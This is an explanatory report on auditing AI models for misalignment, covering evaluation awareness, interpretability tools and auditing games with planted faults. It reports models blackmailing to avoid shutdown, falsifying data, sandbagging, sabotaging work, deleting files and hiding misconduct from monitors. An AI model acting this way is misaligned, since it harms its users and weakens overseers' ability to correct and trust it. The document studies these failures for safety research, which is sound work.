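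Anthropic also used hand-written scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail. o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the other models. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating such results as proof that a model will sometimes resort to blackmail, rather than as a measure of how misaligned it is.

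The results also depended heavily on the tester's software and methods. Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in software that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. In the most complicated scenarios, which concerned strategic deception and self-preservation, the auditor model often failed to stage the situation properly and the scorer failed to track the consequences. Anthropic published no scores for these behaviours, even though they are central to an alignment audit. When Bowman and colleagues used a different auditor agent that chose its own lines of inquiry, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models.

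OpenAI's half included the 13 scenarios described above. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates of scheming, while o4-mini and the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4 did poorly. Overall, the two companies' models did almost equally well. But OpenAI had developed nearly all of these scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so they may have missed weaknesses in Claude. Opus 4 was also harder to grade from its chain of thought. o3 usually wrote openly that it was going to lie, whereas Opus 4 often did much the same thing without saying so.

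### Training a model not to scheme

A month later, OpenAI and Apollo published a study of whether training can remove this kind of behaviour. They measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibited covert action and strategic deception, and required the model to refuse and raise the problem openly if it could not comply.

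OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some rare but serious failures remained. The tests comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them independently of the training scenarios, so the models could not have passed just by memorising what they had seen in training.

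The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, where the rate of deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI used different measures in the two cases, so the reductions are not directly comparable. The gap is still worrying, because one possible explanation is that the models had become better at recognising the artificial tests.

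OpenAI and Apollo edited models' chains of thought to test whether awareness of being evaluated reduces covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being evaluated, the models took more covert actions, and when they inserted such reasoning, the models took fewer. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. At least part of the drop in covert actions after training could therefore come from models recognising the test. OpenAI also acknowledges that training may either remove scheming or teach a model to hide it, and that these outcomes look the same from outside.

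Apollo had privileged access in this study, including to the models' private reasoning. But it also helped build the training environments, so its role was closer to a research partner's than an independent auditor's.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is the main threat to the validity of behavioural tests. It increased during the anti-scheming training and also during ordinary training meant only to make models more capable. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. If awareness increases with capability, developers cannot get rid of it just by leaving out safety training.

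A little algebra shows how much it could distort a result. Suppose a model recognises the test in a fraction *a* of runs, misbehaves at rate *v* in those runs, and misbehaves at rate *u* in the rest. The auditor observes the overall rate:

r = (1 − a)u + av

If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then *v* is zero and the rate the auditor wants to know is *u* = r/(1 − a). That is twice the observed rate if the model recognises half the tests, and 100 times the observed rate if it recognises 99% of them.

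Auditors cannot simply read off the value of *a*, because they usually see only the awareness that a model puts into words. In tests by the AI Security Institute, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it was better than Opus 4.5 at telling tests from real use. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%.

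Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often voiced awareness that it was being evaluated. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. The system card includes this explanation, which Apollo helped write, and states that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

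Apollo was right to decline. A short report of "no egregious misalignment found" would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it as a pass. Lack of time was a problem as well as awareness, since Apollo thought that better experiments might have produced useful evidence if there had been time to build them.

### Apollo's later assessments

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments of several other models released in 2026. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. For GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. How reassuring that is depends on how safe the comparison models are.

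Measured awareness can fall from one model to the next. Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo's September assessment of Astra, however, gave 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Results for the same model can differ between checkpoints, scenarios and reasoning settings, so a single awareness rate describes a model poorly.

Apollo had three days to test Astra in six environments, with access to its chain of thought on two of those days. In one environment, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo then ran a control in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

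The control makes random slips an unlikely explanation. At a rate of 0.17%, Apollo would have expected about 34 false labels in 20,000 runs, with almost no chance of seeing none. The added explanation must have changed Astra's behaviour, though it may have done so by making the model more careful or by making the test easier to recognise. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them, which is harder to explain as carelessness.

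Astra's output expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo believed that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. This time it published the numbers with that warning instead of withholding an assessment.

The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* treats the outside tests as strong evidence of misalignment, and suggests that OpenAI may have trained away individual symptoms without fixing the cause. Another LessWrong essay, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that some of the model's apparent improvements may be warning signs. The test failures show that Astra will sometimes deceive or break the limits of its assignment in a simulation, but not that it has a consistent hidden aim. The suspicion that good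 behaviour is a bad sign needs separate evidence, because otherwise no test result could count in the model's favour.

### Correcting for evaluation awareness

The most direct remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic gave its auditor model a small library of internal documents, code and transcripts of high-stakes work to imitate. OpenAI went further with Astra and used 54,218 real past coding tasks from its own staff. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the software tools' responses.

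A monitoring model flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI gave another model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Output in 9.6% of Astra's runs still showed awareness of a test, compared with 0.76% in the original work.

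Auditors can also exclude runs in which the model mentions a test and recalculate the rate. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% before. The awareness that the models voiced therefore did not explain Astra's advantage. But this method cannot exclude runs in which the model recognised the test without saying so. The monitor also relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's contained less incriminating information than Sol's when it misbehaved. Some of the improvement might therefore be due to the monitor missing misconduct.

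Editing the chain of thought, as OpenAI and Apollo did, measures the effect of awareness more directly, but only when that awareness appears in the text. Researchers with white-box access can also suppress a model's internal representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These methods can show that awareness affects the model's behavior, but they can't fully correct the final rate because none of them gives the auditor a reliable value for *a*.

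### What a clean result can rule out

Even if a model never recognised a test, a run of good results would leave room for failures. The formula given earlier for the chance of missing a rare fault in *n* attempts also yields a 95% upper bound on the rate of misconduct, *p*. The bound is the value of *p* for which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately:

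p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show this. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, the auditor would need about three million runs without a failure.

Apollo's 20,000 control runs with Astra produced no failures, which puts an upper bound of 0.015%, or 150 per million, on the failure rate under those exact conditions. In Apollo's main test, a much smaller sample could easily have missed the problem. If the true failure rate was 0.17%, 100 runs of Astra, the number Apollo used for GPT-5.6 Sol, would have had an 84% chance of showing no false labels.

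The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to produce similar results. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. OpenAI's 13 scenarios, with 100 runs each, make 1,300 runs. If ρ were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 26 independent runs. An auditor therefore usually learns more about a model's general behaviour by writing new scenarios than by repeating the same ones.

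Above all, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Scenarios that auditors design to provoke misconduct may produce far more of it than ordinary use does, but they may also miss a situation where the model would do real damage. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings tested. He nonetheless sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Good behavior in a simulated office cannot establish this on its own, however many times the test is run, because a model with such a goal would have good reason to behave well there.

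## What an interpretability report shows about a model

Passing a behavioural test does not show why a model behaved well. Interpretability researchers look for the reason in the computations between the prompt and the answer. Some of their methods show only that a pattern in the activations accompanies a behaviour. Others show that changing the pattern changes the behaviour, which is much stronger evidence that the pattern helps cause it. Much of the published work is Anthropic's research on its own models, so that evidence comes from a developer rather than an independent auditor.

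### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. At any one layer, the activations for that token form a vector, *h*, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A linear probe turns this list into a single score:

score = w·h + b

To compute w·h, researchers multiply each number in *h* by the matching weight in *w* and add the results; *b* is a constant. They fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples, such as activations recorded during honest and deceptive answers, so that the deceptive ones score higher. They then choose a threshold and treat any score above it as an alarm.

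A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information that separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones. The model may not use that information, and the information may not concern deception. If most of the deceptive examples were about money and most of the honest ones were about the weather, the probe may just be detecting talk of money. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by testing the probe on new subjects and new kinds of lies.

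A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *c* is a constant vector, and each *f* measures how active one feature is. Nearly all the *f* values are zero for any given token. In a common version, training minimises

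‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers, or another model, then examine the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label.

The label on an autoencoder feature is a guess about what the feature represents. A feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" might respond to forged documents, spam and bad fiction alike. The autoencoder shows that a direction recurs in the model's activations and tends to accompany certain kinds of text, which makes it a good source of hypotheses. But it never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the part it leaves out may include a concept that matters to an auditor.

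### Tools that turn activations into text

Some newer tools express an activation in words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which words an activation disposes a model to write, now or later in the text. They measured how a small change in *h* at a given layer would alter the activations at the final layer. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gave them a matrix, *J*, for each layer. The lens is then:

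lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

*W* is the model's own matrix for converting final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Sorting the tokens by these proportions gives a ranked list. The averaging matters because a measurement on a single prompt would mix an activation's general meaning with its role in that prompt.

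In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens list contained "panic" at the comma where the model's reasoning turned towards this plan, and "fake" at the word "add". Both appeared before the model had written any word suggesting deception. An investigator can use such a list to decide where to look in a long transcript, but it doesn't establish that the model felt panic.

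Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that represents a model's activations in whole sentences. One model translates an activation into text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one, according to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. A sentence can express relations that a list of single tokens cannot, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that free-text methods require more resources and carry a greater risk of confabulation. A good reconstruction shows that the description as a whole carries information about the activation, but individual statements in it may still be false.

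The same post reports that the tool found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. If the tool produced such descriptions at random, the two rates should have been similar. But benchmark problems also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, and the tool may have been responding to those differences, so real coding work would make a better comparison.

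### Causal evidence from steering

All these readings are correlational. To find out whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers steer the model, adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever *v* represents, and a negative α suppresses it. The vector *v* may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder or the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In a related method called ablation, researchers remove the part of *h* that lies along *v*.

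If the behaviour changes, researchers have causal evidence, but they still need to show that the content of *v* mattered. Any large disturbance can make a model behave strangely, so they repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same size. Even after this check, *v* may combine two concepts, or the model may never produce the altered activations in normal use.

### A worked case: Claude Sonnet 4.5

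Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an investigation that used several of these methods in turn. Anthropic had given the model 100 artificial scenarios with a temptation to misbehave, such as a chance to delete incriminating files. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic then investigated whether the model would have behaved as well if it had not recognised the tests.

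The researchers first looked for changes inside the model during training by running several checkpoints on their alignment tests and comparing the activity of sparse autoencoder features. The features that became more active included four labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Those that became less active included one for mystical-sounding, often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts describing misaligned AIs. The comparison was therefore evidence both that the model had become better at spotting tests and that it had lost some bad tendencies.

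They also used a technique that researchers at Goodfire had published, which exaggerates the difference between two models. The technique replaces the new model's score for each candidate token with:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model and α set to 1, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested more frequently than the ordinary model did, and often earlier in its answer. In one scenario, only the amplified model mentioned a test. This suggests that the ordinary model had some information about the test even when it did not mention it.

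Anthropic then suppressed 14 vectors: the four features, six others that seemed related, and four differences between paired prompts. Suppressing each one made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some also led to misconduct, mostly in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced the mentions by less and produced no misconduct, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the result. This control is less complete for the paired-prompt vectors, because Anthropic did not standardise their size. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by hand and excluded garbled answers.

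One transcript shows why the result is still hard to interpret. Without steering, the model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed a test-related vector, it deleted them. Anthropic sees this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such misconduct, so the steering may simply have impaired its thinking.

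The effect of suppression varied greatly between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it led to misconduct in one or a few cases, while in a test about financial crime it led to none. An earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly than the final model, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Even under the most effective suppression, the final model stayed below Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% in the original scenarios. Anthropic therefore concluded that the final model had improved in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

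Steering shows what can change a model's behaviour, but not what normally changes it. To test the latter, the researchers had the earlier checkpoint answer each of the 100 prompts ten times without steering, and checked whether the four features predicted misconduct. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance and accounted for a small part of the variation.

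Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and the evidence supports this for some of the scenarios. The 8–9% misconduct rate measured with the model's test awareness suppressed is not an estimate of misconduct in real use, because suppression may have removed only part of that awareness or also impaired the model's judgement. The evidence also does not show that the model was hiding bad intentions. As Anthropic notes, recognising a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles.

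### What the 2026 studies added

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result of a similar experiment on that model. Suppression modestly increased some misconduct, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to assist misuse in realistic conditions than the tests indicated, or that checking for a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same safeguard would operate in real use. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to test which explanation is right. He also reports that steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness, so the experiment may have left the model's recognition of tests largely intact.

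With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic extended this work from finished models to training, and the system card has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, an automated system identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. It then sampled transcripts periodically during training and used the features to flag some of them. The researchers also studied why the model sometimes took overly aggressive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion" and reports that the researchers used gradients to estimate which ones had a causal effect. Gradients only estimate the effects of small changes, so researchers would still need a steering experiment to confirm the result.

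Two system cards from June 2026 report evidence about a model's intent and awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that its internal representations indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, though a representation of "transgressive" could also arise because the situation resembles a forbidden one. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this distinction had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

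When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and referred readers to its August risk report for the reasoning. A board member who wants to know how much of that rating rests on the study of the model's internals therefore has to follow the argument across two documents.

Gurnee and colleagues re-examined Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens, running it 30 times in each of six versions of a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never attempted blackmail, but it wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

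The earlier experiment used different vectors and scenarios, so the agreement between the two experiments strengthens the case that recognizing a test restrained this model, at least in artificial scenarios like these.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models with planted faults. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" ranked high in its activations on 40 ordinary coding requests, but almost never did in a normal model's. The lens found nothing on other kinds of request, which fits a fault confined to coding, so an auditor who tried only ordinary conversation would have missed it. A second model had a hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored its answers, and the lens found "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions. The researchers already knew this second model's aim, so they knew which words to count.

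### Rare deception and false alarms

When a developer uses such tools to monitor millions of answers, even a small error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only about 0.9% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

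In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are deceptive, *t* the share of those that the probe catches, and *q* the share of honest answers it flags by mistake, then:

share of alarms that are correct = tp / (tp + q(1 − p))

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A developer could report that figure truthfully and still badly mislead a board about how the probe performs in use. If only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 honest answers for half its alarms to be correct.

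The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how often the model deceives. If the model never deceived anyone, the probe would still raise about 10,000 alarms per million answers, and chance would commonly move that total by 100 in either direction. The 100 deceptive answers in the example raise the expected total by only 94, so a regulator who saw only the count could not tell that model from one that never deceives.

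Such a probe is still useful as a filter. Reviewers would read about 10,000 answers instead of a million, and a flagged answer would be 94 times as likely to be deceptive as a random one. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 47% of the answers flagged by both would be deceptive. Independence is hard to meet, because two tools that read the same activations may both wrongly flag, say, a short story about a liar.

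### How far to trust this evidence

The main advantage of studying a model's internals is that researchers do not have to rely on the model's own account. A chain of thought may omit the reason for an action, and a model asked about its motives may give a false answer. In the fabricated-bug case, researchers using the J-lens found signs of deception before the model's text contained any. Steering also lets researchers examine what the model would do if it did not recognise that it was being tested, which ordinary prompting cannot cleanly show.

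The main weakness of interpretability tools is that they are much better at finding a problem, such as deception, than at showing that a model has none. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes this argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). To rule out deception, researchers would need a nearly complete account of what a model computes, but current methods leave parts unexplained and introduce errors. He expects tests of a model's behaviour to fall short too, and recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

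In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A plain linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. Probes built on a small number of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

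Anthropic's later work answers part of this criticism. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, the researchers did not know in advance which concept to look for, and the autoencoder gave them candidates to test by steering. A linear probe could not have found those candidates. But the same features only weakly predicted the model's natural behaviour, consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that such features make poor detectors. An auditor might therefore use an autoencoder to identify possible problems and a probe to monitor for a known one.

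Nanda's broader objection still stands. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their lens is sufficient for monitoring. It can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of the lists it produces. They also found that a model can carry out well-practised computations outside the representations that the lens covers. Misconduct that training had reinforced often enough might become just as automatic and go undetected.

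Several explanations can also fit the same data, as the two readings of the Opus 4.6 experiment show. Using more models to interpret the results may not help if those models share blind spots, as they may in automated audits. The LessWrong essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to the evaluators in that card. The same objection applies when one Claude model labels another's features.

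Interpretability findings can also become weaker evidence if developers train models on them. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its activations even without an interruption, and its behaviour improved. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed those representations, so here the words did reflect a real change. The experiment also shows that a developer can change what the lens displays. If a company kept training a model until a deception probe stopped flagging it, the probe's result would no longer be independent evidence, because the model might have come to represent deception in a form that the probe could not detect.

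### Why outsiders can rarely check, and what Goodfire changes

An outsider repeating any of these experiments needs to read the model's activations and, for steering, to change them. In practice, that requires either the weights or a developer willing to run the auditor's code on its own servers. Ordinary outside testing provides neither. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an interface for 10 business days. It assessed the model's effect on AI research and did not attempt to assess its alignment, so its work does not check Anthropic's claims about what happens inside the model.

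Outsiders can check the methods more easily than the findings. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes how an outside writer reproduced a small J-lens example on a model with public weights. This reproduction supports the claim that the technique works as described, but it cannot confirm that suppressing certain words made Claude attempt blackmail. Anthropic also invited commentary from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness had inspired much of the work. Experts can find flaws in the reasoning this way, but they could miss an error in the code or a poor choice of transcripts.

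According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models while it helps to monitor training runs. This could be valuable for safety, because OpenAI can still change a model during training, and outside specialists may notice patterns that its own staff have missed.

The change is smaller for a board or a government. Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI has asked Apollo, but not Goodfire, to reach a verdict on a stated safety claim. Goodfire publishes a selection of its findings, which may not show how many searches found nothing or which problems remain unsolved. Other researchers still won't have the weights to repeat the analysis. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests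 that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI may want to buy is not a disinterested reviewer.

Goodfire could produce stronger public evidence without publishing weights. For example, it could write down a claim and a test before examining a checkpoint, then report the result whatever it was. A second auditor could also choose the prompts for a repeat run inside OpenAI. Neither step appears in OpenAI's description of the assignment.

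### What a report must state

A board or regulator that intends to rely on an interpretability report should find the following in it:

- the claim that the researchers tested, and what result would have counted against it
- which checkpoint they examined, and how it differs from the model that people now use
- who did the work, with what access, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it
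- how the researchers chose their features, words or vectors, how many they tried, and how many produced nothing
- for a probe, its rates of detection and false alarm on kinds of data it was not trained on, and the share of its alarms that would be correct if the misconduct were as rare as expected
- for a steering experiment, the strength of the intervention, the results with random vectors of equal size, and the number of garbled answers left out
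- the number of separate scenarios as well as the number of runs, with results for each scenario
- what the tool cannot read, such as certain layers, concepts without a single-token name, or the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to rebuild
- whether the developer has used this tool, or its findings, to train the model
- the other explanations that fit the data, and the experiments that would distinguish between them

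## Testing the auditors on models with planted faults

An audit that finds nothing wrong is reassuring only if the same methods would probably have found a fault if there were one. Auditors cannot learn this from ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain which of them have faults. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden fault into a model, and a second team looks for it without knowing what it is. The teams then compare the second team's report with what the first team did. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

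A game can measure an auditor's detection rate, which is the share of faulty models the auditor catches, and false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models the auditor wrongly flags as faulty. An auditor who flags every model has a perfect detection rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Several of the best-known games measured only the detection rate.

### Games with human auditors

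In an influential early auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to please the system that scored its answers and to conceal that aim. Three of four blinded teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate. A method that worked only 25% of the time would still succeed in at least three of four attempts about 5% of the time. The teams also had no models without a hidden aim to examine, so the game did not measure how often they would have reported one where none existed.

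*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, formed a red team that prepared five models. Two sandbagged and three were clean, though some of the clean ones had harmless oddities, such as occasionally switching languages while reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had the models' weights, their test results and a small trusted model for comparison, and had to identify which models sandbagged and on which tests.

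In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do almost anything except train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three clean models of sandbagging, and the only model it considered fit to deploy was a sandbagger. One of the clean models was a copy of the trusted model, enlarged with layers that did nothing. The team found it suspicious that this copy repeated commands that had already failed, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the team's stated confidence is probably inflated.

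The blue team based most of its predictions on trying different prompts. It expected a sandbagger's scores to jump when a prompt stopped it from underperforming on purpose, but clean models often improved just as much, even with prompts unrelated to the task. Probes for deception did better, giving consistently high readings on the sandbagger that the team wrongly cleared. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on those readings, partly because harmless behaviours in other models had also triggered them.

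In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training the missed sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its hidden ability, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that the model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance. It had no time to try the method on the one task where the other sandbagger underperformed. Later analysis showed that doing so would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it. The method could also mislead, because it raised one clean model's score on a science test by 10 points.

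These results do not show that auditors generally do worse than chance. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models and flagged no clean ones. Taylor and colleagues give no overall detection rate because they had only ten models and one blue team.

Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit in a similar way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two clean versions. An automated agent tested all five using about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model.

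The researchers had not trained the three sabotaging models to hide from an audit, yet the agent's report and average scores revealed only one of them. The agent had usually flagged the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts, but the system lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts, many containing unrelated misbehaviour, into averages and a summary. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An outside auditor who receives only a developer's averages could miss a model that had openly written about its plan to sabotage the company.

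The perfect score also covers only five models, so the true error rates could still be high. At 95% confidence, catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Clearing two clean models out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

### Games with automated auditors

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again, whereas researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another agent wrote new tests of behaviour, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to. That figure reflects how well the agent writes tests, not the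 share of faults it would catch.

AuditBench is a much larger set of targets, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or presenting a fake solution to an impossible programming task. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which worked better.

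The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and usually had one additional tool. After each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
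| Black-box prompting tools that the agent operated itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same prompting tools, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Anthropic's Petri system | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The prompting tools let the agent write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model continue raw text, or have it write the user's next message. These formats may bring out information that a normal chat would not.

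These rates overstate how useful the audits are, because a list of ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, is not very useful to a board. AuditBench also does not provide a false-alarm rate, because every model in the set has a planted behaviour.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

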